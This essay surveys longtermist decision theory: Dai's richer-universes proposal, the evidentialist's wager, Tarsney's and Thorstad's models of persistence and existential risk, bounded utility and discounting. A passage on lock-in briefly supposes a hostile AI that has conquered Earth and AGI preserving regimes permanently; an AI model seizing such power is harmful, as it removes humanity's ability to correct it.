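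Dai has in mind a project for a superintelligence descended from us, not for people today. It would first determine whether the project was wise, then spend part of our universe's resources searching for richer universes. The project could easily go wrong, because no experiment could correct a philosophical mistake about how to value strange beings in other universes. Dai therefore wants our civilisation to become better at philosophy, and hopes that advanced AI will help people correct their philosophical errors instead of simply deferring to them.

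Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He recommends getting into a position to find out what the right choice is, rather than doing the equivalent of paying the mugger now. This makes his proposal much less risky, though a civilisation that spent most of its resources on finding out would still have let a remote possibility dominate its choices.

One reader pointed out that if Bostrom's ancestor simulations are common, we may be many levels down, with ordinary universes between us and any rich one. Dai replied that richer universes would also contain direct simulations of us, which we could still try to influence. He conceded that the attempt would use up resources in all the ordinary simulations as well, but suggested that our descendants could use up fewer by waiting until a period of history that fewer ancestor simulations cover.

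### The two-envelopes objection

Dai thought that even a total utilitarian whose concern has an upper limit could value influence over richer universes several orders of magnitude more than anything achievable in our universe. A reader replied that Dai seemed to be repeating the two-envelopes error.

In the original puzzle, one sealed envelope contains twice as much money as another. A woman holding one of them reasons that the other is equally likely to contain double or half as much, so on average it is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much as hers. But if she held the other envelope, she could use the same reasoning to prefer this one. Her mistake is to treat the amount in her own envelope as a fixed unit, when it differs between the two cases.

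Comparisons between universes can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose someone gives 10 per cent credence to a theory on which a small and a large universe matter equally, and 90 per cent to one on which the large universe matters a million times as much. If we set the small universe's value at 1 on both theories, the large one is worth about 900,000 on average. If we instead set the large universe's value at 1, the small one is worth about 0.1 on average, which makes the large one about ten times as valuable. The reader argued that anyone with 10 per cent credence in equal value should not end up with a ratio of 100.

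Dai replied that instead of averaging the theories, he would give each way of distributing concern across a universe its own delegates in the moral parliament, with seats in proportion to its plausibility. He asked the reader to imagine learning that our universe could support 10 to the power 10¹²⁰ operations instead of 10¹²⁰. He guessed that over 80 per cent of his delegates who care about astronomical waste would then consider the universe at least a hundred times as valuable. The reader put the figure at 50 or 60 per cent.

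This reply avoids the two-envelopes error but weakens Dai's conclusion. Even if a large group of delegates cares overwhelmingly about richer universes, it has only its own seats, and the other delegates care about this universe. The reader added that richer universes seem much harder to influence, except perhaps through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. If such trade worked, even people who cared only about larger universes would value resources here, because they could trade them for influence there. Dai didn't think acausal trade was much more likely to work than the other methods on his list. Either way, someone concerned about richer universes has reason to prevent extinction here, because only a surviving civilisation could try to influence them.

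### Correlated decisions and the evidentialist's wager

Dai's proposals depend on what our descendants might be able to do. But on some theories of choice, a person's decision today is already relevant to distant people she will never affect. In causal decision theory, only an act's expected effects count, whereas in evidential decision theory, what the act indicates about the world also counts.

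*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that altruists should usually follow the evidential theory even if they think it is probably false. In its main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a highly reliable predictor expected the person to take only B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both.

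| Choice | Lives saved if B is full | Lives saved if B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes always saves one more life than taking only B, and causal decision theory recommends it. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only B is evidence that B is full. On evidential decision theory, taking only B saves an average of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. The evidential theory therefore favours taking only B by 8.8 lives, while the causal theory favours taking both by one life.

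Suppose many people elsewhere think like her and face similar choices. Her decision does not cause theirs, so the causal stakes are still one life. But her decision is evidence about what they will do, so the evidential stakes grow with the number of such people.

With 99 per cent credence in the causal theory and 1 per cent in the evidential one, the stakes on the evidential theory must be 99 times as high as those on the causal theory for it to prevail. That is 11.25 times the original ratio of 8.8. If her choice makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, 1,025 of them are enough to raise the stakes that much, because 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 = 11.25.

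MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, citing Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. But if all of them faced such choices and their decisions were correlated with hers this slightly, a credence of about one in 10¹⁵ in the evidential theory would be enough to determine what she does. The wager then looks very much like fanaticism about theories, and someone who distrusts tiny probabilities of enormous stakes has the same reason to distrust the wager.

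The wager depends on the claim that someone unsure about decision theory should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake under it. Suppose box A held only a stick of gum and box B might hold a million doses. Even someone who mostly believed the causal theory would probably give up the gum. In a study by some of the paper's authors and others, people were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher. But someone unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has some solution.

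Correlations can also lower the stakes. If a woman donates her winnings to charity while her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, gives half as much to a cause that undoes such work, her choice is worth only half as much on the evidential theory. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if helpful and harmful correlations balanced out across a vast population. A critic has replied that an imbalance doesn't help someone who doesn't know its direction. If she considers good twins and evil twins equally likely to be in the majority, her choice is no evidence that the world as a whole will go better. A defender of the wager can respond that she knows of at least one agent who reasons as she does and has her values, because she is one herself. That is some reason to expect more good twins than evil ones, but a single case is weak evidence about people in distant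 galaxies.

If the universe is infinite, she may have infinitely many exact copies. Taking only B is then evidence that infinitely many people will be saved, but taking both is too, and ordinary arithmetic treats the two totals as equal. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares the options within larger and larger regions around her and ranks one as better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. Under this rule, the evidential stakes grow without limit as the region expands while the causal stakes stay the same, so any credence above zero in the evidential theory is enough to favor taking only B.

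However, the rule has the awkward consequence that moving the same people to different places can change which option is better, even if none of them fares any better or worse. Anyone who rejects this must accept, given some other plausible assumptions, that many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other. The wager may then give no answer.

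## Whether present actions can affect the far future

Someone who ignores simulations, distant copies and trades between universes can still hope to benefit a vast number of people through ordinary cause and effect, because most of the people our civilisation could ever contain are not yet born. But their number matters to her choice only if her options affect them differently. The value of trying to help them is roughly a product:

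gain ≈ value at stake × change in its probability or quality × chance that the change lasts

In Bostrom's scenario of a billion more years on Earth, 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. A donation that raises the chance of those lives existing by one in a billion is worth ten million lives if the change is sure to last, but only a hundredth of a life if the change has a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney concentrates on whether changes last. Doubts about how much anyone can change the world apply to poverty relief as well as to preventing extinction, but doubts about whether changes last apply mainly to projects aimed at the far future. A project makes a lasting difference only if its effects persist and the same result would not have come about later without it. A campaign for a constitutional right does little for the far future if a later government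 abolishes the right, or if another campaign would have won it ten years later.

Forecasting research gives some grounds for pessimism. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead, and Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts covering more than a century. Tarsney thinks the main obstacle is ignorance rather than lack of power, because an ordinary person who knew the objective chance of every outcome could write a book of instructions for people in key positions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

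### Tarsney's model

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist who can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on trying to prevent the end of civilisation. He estimates that the health programme would add 10,000 years of healthy life, and he treats those years as one unit of value.

He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of lasting that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low. Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point implies a figure five million times higher.

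The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the appearance of a replacement civilisation, either from a new intelligent species on Earth or from elsewhere in space. After such an event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If these events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, this chance is 37 per cent after 10,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 100,000.

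The expected value of the work on survival is:

EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every year after the first thousand. vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. Tarsney assumes six billion people on Earth and 300 million around each star. Settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. In another version, humanity never settles other stars and lasts at most 500 million years.

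The table shows how the results depend on r, with the health programme worth 1.

| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Preventing extinction is better than the health programme if r is below 0.000135 a year (about 1.3 per cent a century) with settlement, or below about one in 80 million a year without it. With settlement, the value rises steeply as r falls, because civilisation has more time and also reaches more stars. While settlers are still spreading through the Milky Way, a tenfold reduction in r multiplies the value by about ten thousand.

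Tarsney finds it plausible but not obvious that r is low enough in the version of the model with settlement. He considers the threshold without settlement extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it. But the threshold depends on his cautious inputs. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and civilisation around the Sun eventually produced a hundred times as much value as today, preventing extinction would be the better option without settlement for any r below 0.006 a year.

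Even where preventing extinction is the better option, most of its value may come fairly early. If one event occurs every 100,000 years, 99 per cent of the value comes within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that people who care about the long term should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

### How much depends on small probabilities

Nobody knows r, and using its average value would be a mistake. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million. The average is about one in 200, and at that rate preventing extinction would be nearly worthless. But at the lower rate it would be worth 47 million units, so a 50 per cent chance of that rate gives it an expected value of over 23 million.

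Tarsney uses deliberately low probabilities to show how strong this effect is. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if settlement happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of one in a million or less. Preventing extinction is still worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. When he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build the computers Bostrom envisaged, each supporting 10²⁵ minds, the figure rises to about 1.6 × 10¹¹, although the probability that all three conditions hold is only one in a trillion.

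The donation also has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, so the chance that it matters and all three conditions hold is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Anyone who rejects fanaticism can reasonably object to relying on such a small probability. Pooling many donations would raise the chance that they make a difference, but not the chance of settlement, low risk or vast computers.

A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would be too low to affect the calculation. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that such judgements are partly subjective. With more optimistic estimates of the donation's effect and the conditions, the case could depend on probabilities of around one in 100 million. He concludes that doubts about persistence are serious but do not refute longtermism for someone willing to maximise expected value.

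### If the danger continues

Many people who want more work on existential risk also believe that the risk is very high. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief usually weakens their case.

He starts with a model by Toby Ord in which each century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving one century, a 0.64 chance of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is:

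0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v + … = 4v

Now suppose we remove this century's risk entirely but leave the later risks unchanged:

v + 0.8v + 0.64v + … = 5v

The gain is only v, the value of one century. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a century, the total would rise from 999v to 1,000v, which is the same gain. In general, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r, where r is the risk per century, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv. A lower risk makes the future more valuable but leaves less risk to remove, and these two effects cancel exactly.

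On this model, removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about one year of life, if ten billion people lived through the century. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less on more pessimistic estimates of the risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 per cent, but 0.5v when it is 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad shows that growth sharpens the contrast. If the value of each century increased with the cube of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 60v at a risk of 20 per cent, but 75 million v at 0.2 per cent. Without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century at once would still be worth only five-ninths of v.

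High risk still gives people a strong reason to protect themselves. In the simple series, the share of the gain that falls in the present century equals the risk, so it is a fifth when the risk is 20 per cent and a thousandth when it is 0.1 per cent. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today might by themselves justify some efforts to reduce the risk, but he disputes the claim that the benefits are astronomical.

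### Whether the danger will pass

The astronomical figure can return if we live in a time of perils that soon ends. Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at r per century for N centuries and then drops permanently. The main part of the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then:

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future

The table gives the full gain from removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk, in units of v.

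| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger must end soon because, at a 20 per cent risk per century, humanity would have only about a one-in-70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries. The risk must also fall very low, or the safe future will not last long enough to be worth much more than the present century.

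Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce the risk so much. Even if all countries acted as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would consider the interests of at most twenty times as many people, far short of the change the argument requires.

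Aschenbrenner's growth model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

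Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A colony on Mars might not survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI that had already conquered Earth. Settlements around other stars could be better protected by distance, but they are probably thousands of years away.

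These objections make an early end to the danger doubtful, but the possibility still matters in an expected-value calculation. If there were a 10 per cent chance that two dangerous centuries would be followed by a risk of only 0.01 per cent per century, that chance would add 16v to the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. It would add less than 0.1v only if the probability were below about one in 1,600. Someone who dismisses tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can still take a 10 per cent chance seriously.

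### Missing factors in the estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives assumes that humanity could last a billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be only about two in a million, which is about a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimists' estimate for the present century.

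Thorstad accepts Bostrom's arithmetic but finds it misleading, because people today have little control over the risks that later generations take. If one generation ran a 10 per cent risk, about 100,000 others would have to cut theirs from one in a million to zero to offset it.

Estimates of the cost of reducing one risk may also ignore other risks. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. On their most favourable figures, this would cost about 12 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 if humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century, and then to $250 if the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. His benchmark for global health spending is about $100 per year of life saved. The same two changes raise the least favourable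 estimate from about $1,600 to over $3 million.

The number of future people is uncertain even if humanity survives. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Some people expect groups with large families to reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children do not always adopt their parents' preferences. He grants that long-range projections are uncertain and that digital populations might grow very differently. Even a 1 per cent chance of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would contribute over three thousand times as many expected lives as the high end of Geruso and Spears's projection.

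Thorstad also reruns Tarsney's model with slower settlement, in which colonists take a thousand years to fill each new home before moving another five light years, and so spread at 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. The highest rate of nullifying events at which preventing extinction still has the higher expected value falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 a year. This weakens the longtermist case, but the change is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate itself, which Tarsney cannot confine to the range between one in 100 and one in 10²⁰.

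### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also argue that these options do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

One of their examples is the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s. Thorstad reports their estimate that the search cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save. The example avoids much of the forecasting problem. Astronomers only needed to predict that an impact might kill everyone and that finding the asteroid early would help, not what people would do in a million years.

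Such figures are less impressive if humanity faces a continuing risk of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that an Earth-bound humanity could have 10¹⁴ future people, but Thorstad calculates that a 20 per cent risk per century reduces the expected number to 4 × 10¹⁰. If the cost of saving a life through asteroid detection rose by the same factor of 2,500, it would be $350, still much less than the several thousand dollars it costs through the best global health programmes. But early asteroid searches may have been unusually cost-effective, so they are weak evidence about the cost of reducing larger risks such as engineered pandemics.

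### What could become permanent this century

Tarsney suspects that improvements to values and institutions fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such improvements or would have made them anyway. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this may soon change, because civilisation could enter a state this century that it would be extremely unlikely ever to leave. The paper considers this "lock-in" at least as likely as extinction.

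One possible cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Human rulers die, and their successors may abandon their policies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AGI enforcing a constitution could preserve it indefinitely, because the AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with the original ones.

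The division of space could also become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. Interstellar distances make targets hard to hit, clouds of dust could shield them, and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the groups that first settled each region might keep it, along with their values and form of government.

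Short-lived political changes could then have very long-lasting effects. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then obtain AGI and make the regime permanent.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that institutions become permanent this century, and a campaign has a one-in-10,000 chance of making them 1 per cent better if they do. The campaign is then worth a ten-millionth of the future's value, about as much as raising the probability of survival by one in ten million, even if it achieves nothing otherwise. Its organisers would need to foresee only the decades before institutions become permanent, not the next million years.

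However, the argument requires these arrangements to be extraordinarily reliable. A constitution with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each year would probably fail within 10,000 years. The claim that either arrangement could last for billions of years rests on theory, because nobody has yet observed a war between star systems or an AI preserving an institution for even a century.

A permanent institution, such as an AI-enforced world government, might also end the time of perils by controlling dangerous technologies. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper, so his case against an early fall in risk is incomplete. But bad institutions could also become permanent, so anyone trying to influence them risks making a lasting mistake if they misjudge which changes would be improvements.

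## Capping value or discounting it with time and distance

If an agent's utility has a ceiling, no prize can be large enough to make up for a sufficiently small probability. The simplest view of this kind is what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls bounded total utilitarianism:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the well-being levels of everyone who ever lives, and f is a function that always rises with the total but never exceeds some limit. Wilkinson notes that someone who thinks goodness has no limit can still use a capped function as her utility function. The cap then describes her attitude to risk.

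A convenient example is f(W) = W/(W + K), where W is the total and K is a constant. It climbs from 0 towards 1 and is halfway there when W equals K. If each good life adds one unit, and b units exist whatever the agent does, then adding x lives is worth:

f(b + x) − f(b) = Kx / [(b + K)(b + K + x)]

Take the earlier choice between saving ten lives for certain and a 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives. Let K be a trillion, and suppose for now that b is zero. Saving the ten is worth 10⁻¹¹. The vast future would be worth almost 1, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of it is worth 10⁻³⁰. Without the cap the gamble was ten million times better than saving the ten, and with it the gamble is 10¹⁹ times worse. Raising the prize would not help, because no prize can be worth more than 1. (This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas find so hard to accept.)

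Intuition gives some support to a cap on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. It seems wrong to give up a guarantee of this for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, however good. But that judgement requires only that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the greatest possible value, so the cap could still be very high.

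The height of the ceiling determines how much of Bostrom's argument survives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) cites an estimate that about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If b includes only those people and K is a trillion, the value so far is 0.09. Another 10¹⁴ people, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth, would bring it to 0.99, and 10¹⁶ people would bring it to 0.9999. An agent with this K has a strong reason to prevent extinction and almost none to settle other galaxies. If K were 10⁴⁰, settlement would matter a great deal, but so would the 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives.

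### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The total includes everyone, everywhere, so b cannot be limited to people on Earth. The table shows how many lives we would have to save for certain to match the value of the 10⁻³⁰ gamble, with K still a trillion.

| Happy lives that exist either way | Certain lives the gamble is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10³¹ | 10 |
| 10³⁵ | 100,000 |
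| 10⁴⁰ | 99 million |
| Any number, with no cap | 100 million |

The agent should save the ten people if there are fewer than about 10³¹ happy lives elsewhere and gamble if there are more, although neither option affects those lives.

The capped view therefore violates separability, the principle that the ranking of an agent's options should not depend on things those options leave unchanged. Philosophers first raised this objection against the average view, on which whether having a child makes the world better or worse can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson uses it against people who reject fanaticism. He starts with Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two gambles should not change which gamble is better. The function in the table violates this principle.

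With some capped functions, such as f(W) = 1 − e^(−W/K), adding a fixed background value does not change how options rank, because it scales every gain and loss by the same factor. However, this function has no lower bound, and it falls exponentially as the total W becomes more negative.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, examines a more general argument. Besides separability, it uses transitivity and stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. It runs as follows:

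1. Someone who rejects fanaticism must refuse some trade in a chain like the devil's. At that point she has a chance p + ε of a value v, and she turns down a chance p of V + v, however large V is.
2. Suppose that v, in the cases covered by p, is the value of something that happened in ancient Egypt. It is then part of both options.
3. Without Egypt, the choice is between a chance ε of v and a chance p of V. Since p is larger than ε and V is larger than v, stochastic dominance favours the second.
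4. By separability, putting Egypt back cannot reverse this. She should therefore have accepted the trade.

Jeffrey Russell showed that fanaticism, stochastic dominance and full separability are jointly inconsistent, so an argument from the last two to the first cannot be sound. In his example, one ticket pays out a St Petersburg gamble if a coin lands heads and another pays out the same gamble on tails, so the two are equally good. Each then gains a second prize identical to the heads ticket's. Two heads prizes together give a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. A tails prize and a heads prize give a 1/2 chance of 2, with the other chances the same, so this pair is better. Adding the same prize to both tickets has broken the tie, which full separability rules out.

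Wilkinson fixes this by requiring separability only when the background is statistically independent of the options, as ancient Egypt normally is. He then supposes that the agent is very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. If her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with a scale of 10³¹ lives, saving ten people raises her chance of passing any given total by at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives raises it by about 5 × 10⁻³¹ at the middle of the curve, and also raises it by more than saving ten people does at every other total. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance once she includes the background. The restricted separability principle then implies that it is better without the background too.

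The restricted principle is plausible because anything she learned about Egypt would add the same amount to both options. But Wilkinson points out that, together with stochastic dominance, it implies not only fanaticism but almost every verdict of expected value theory. It therefore rules out even mild caution about risks to large populations. Someone who thinks such caution is reasonable has reason to doubt the principle, whatever they think about tiny probabilities, but they must still explain why facts about Egypt should affect the choice.

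### When a capped agent acts like an uncapped one

The table also shows the cap losing its effect as the background grows. For a smooth function and a small change x:

f(b + x) ≈ f(b) + f′(b)x + ½f″(b)x²

where f′ is the slope of the function and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If x is small enough for the last term to be negligible, an option's expected utility is f(b) + f′(b) × (expected value of x). Both f(b) and f′(b) are the same for every option, so the agent simply picks the option with the most expected lives. In the example, curvature reduces the worth of a gain by a factor of 1 + x/(b + K). Against a background of 10⁴⁰ lives, a prize of 10³⁸ loses only about 1 per cent.

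*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that if alien civilisations are numerous, people with capped values should act very much like people without them. Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for other views on which value is not a simple sum, including the average view. In their example, ten billion people live at level 1, and we can either raise them all to level 2 or create many new people at level 1.5. If there is nobody else in the world, the first option is better on the average view, however many people we could create. But if there were also 10¹¹ past people whose lives averaged zero, creating 10¹¹ new people would be better, because it would bring the overall average to 0.76, while raising the ten billion to level 2 would bring it to only 0.18.

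Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates that have lived over the past 500 million years. They also calculate that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach, so if civilisations are common, over 99 per cent of them should be beyond our influence. But the capped total depends on the sum of well-being, and Tarsney and Thomas think the average for small wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. Past animals may therefore add little. If so, the argument depends on aliens that nobody has detected.

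A capped function is nearly linear over a possible gain only if that gain is small compared with the distance over which the function bends. A large background population ensures this for only some functions. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent as an example of f. If f is tanh(W/K), then once W is well above K, each extra K lives cuts the slope by about the same factor, however many people already exist. With K at a trillion and a known background of 10⁴⁰ lives, the next trillion lives would add 86 per cent of the value still available, so the agent would save the ten people.

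The approximation may also hold but have little effect on what an agent does. In the table's last capped case, the background leaves only 10⁻²⁸ of the scale unused. An agent that cares only about V will still rank its options by expected lives, because the same tiny slope multiplies the expected lives in every option. If it also cares about keeping promises or looking after its children, those concerns will determine nearly all its choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore notes that a cap can support Bostrom's kind of argument only if we are not already close to it. An agent near its cap would also care far more about large losses than about large gains.

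Capping the difference an act makes, instead of the total, also removes the aliens from the calculation. But then the value depends on how the work is divided. One person who added 10¹⁵ lives would count this as worth 0.999. If ten thousand people each added 10¹¹ lives, each would count their own contribution as worth 0.09, and these would add up to 909 for the same number of lives.

### If harm has no floor

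The case for capping the value of good outcomes does not carry over to bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either end this future painlessly before it began or make it ten times larger. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, apparently swapping the two outcomes.) Many people would accept something like this threshold, even if they doubt that a utopia ten times larger would be ten times better.

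Suppose, then, that good has a ceiling and harm has no floor. Let the common-sense utopia be worth about 1, close to the ceiling, and let the same resources devoted to suffering be worth −1. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future is worth −10²². If q is the chance of that future and survival otherwise leads to utopia, the expected value of survival is:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

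This is negative whenever q is above about one in 10²². *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the result as a reason to reject the view, since it could make human extinction look desirable. The view is also still fanatical, because the cap removes tiny chances of enormous good from the calculation but keeps tiny chances of enormous harm, which no remaining good is large enough to offset.

A floor at −1 would fix the calculation, because survival would then be a bad bet only if the worst future were about as likely as the best. But in a world already close to the floor, ten times as much suffering would hardly count as worse, and few people who find the ceiling intuitive would also find the floor intuitive.

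### Discounting by time

A discount rate r divides the value of anything t years away by (1 + r)ᵗ. Small rates have drastic effects over long periods.

| Years from now | Value left at 1% a year | Value left at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives lived 10,000 years from now would together count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one present life, but at 0.1 per cent they would count for about 5 × 10³³ present lives.

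Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but he did not say how much. He was referring to the value lost through delay, and had not yet compared delay with extinction. His remark is most plausible for simulated minds near Earth. By his figures, one star could support 3 × 10¹⁵ such lives per second. If they began in a thousand years, a 1 per cent annual discount would still leave the equivalent of over 10¹¹ per second.

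It holds up badly for biological settlers. Light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster, and an annual discount rate of 0.1 per cent leaves about 10⁻⁴³⁴¹ of the original value after ten million years. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, the loss from a one-second delay, if it fell ten million years from now, would outweigh one present life only if the discount rate were below about 0.0003 per cent a year.

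Discounting weakens Bostrom's preference for safety over speed even more. A delay postpones the whole future, so each year of delay reduces the future's discounted value by a fraction r, the annual discount rate. If survival is otherwise nearly certain, raising its probability by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 0.01/r years. That is ten years at a rate of 0.1 per cent and one year at 1 per cent, compared with Bostrom's ten million. Someone who discounts at these rates could accept a noticeable risk of extinction to bring a good future forward by a decade or two.

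A time discount also doesn't stop Pascal's mugger, who can promise his reward for tomorrow or make it large enough to offset the discount. Discounting limits total value only if something else, such as the energy of the stars, limits how much value can exist in any one year.

The usual objection to discounting is that when someone lives is no reason to care less about them. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, burying nuclear waste that will kill eight billion people in 10,000 years is less bad than a one-in-10³³ risk of a single death today. At the same rate, a Roman two thousand years ago should have let over 400 million people die in our time to prevent one death in his. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting moral goods, but he doubts they can do so without compromise if their acts might affect infinitely many people.

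Later people may be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less, and they may never exist. These are better reasons to give the future less weight, and neither requires discounting well-being. The calculation should already include both possibilities, and a discount for the risk that later people never exist would count that risk twice. A constant yearly risk of extinction has the same mathematical form as a discount, which is why it had such a large effect in Tarsney's model, but we could reduce that risk, and evidence might show that it is lower than we thought.

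If someone is unsure whether to discount, and she averages over the possible rates with just 1 per cent credence in a rate of zero, the far future always keeps at least 1 per cent of its undiscounted value. One per cent of Bostrom's numbers is still astronomical, so discounting stops the far future from dominating decisions only for people who are almost certain they should discount or who refuse to average.

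### Discounting by distance

An agent could instead give people less weight the farther away they are. If inhabited planets are spread evenly, the number at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. Weights that fell with the square of distance would therefore give equally thick shells of space the same influence, and the total weight would grow without limit in an infinite universe. To keep the total finite, the weights must fall faster than the cube of distance.

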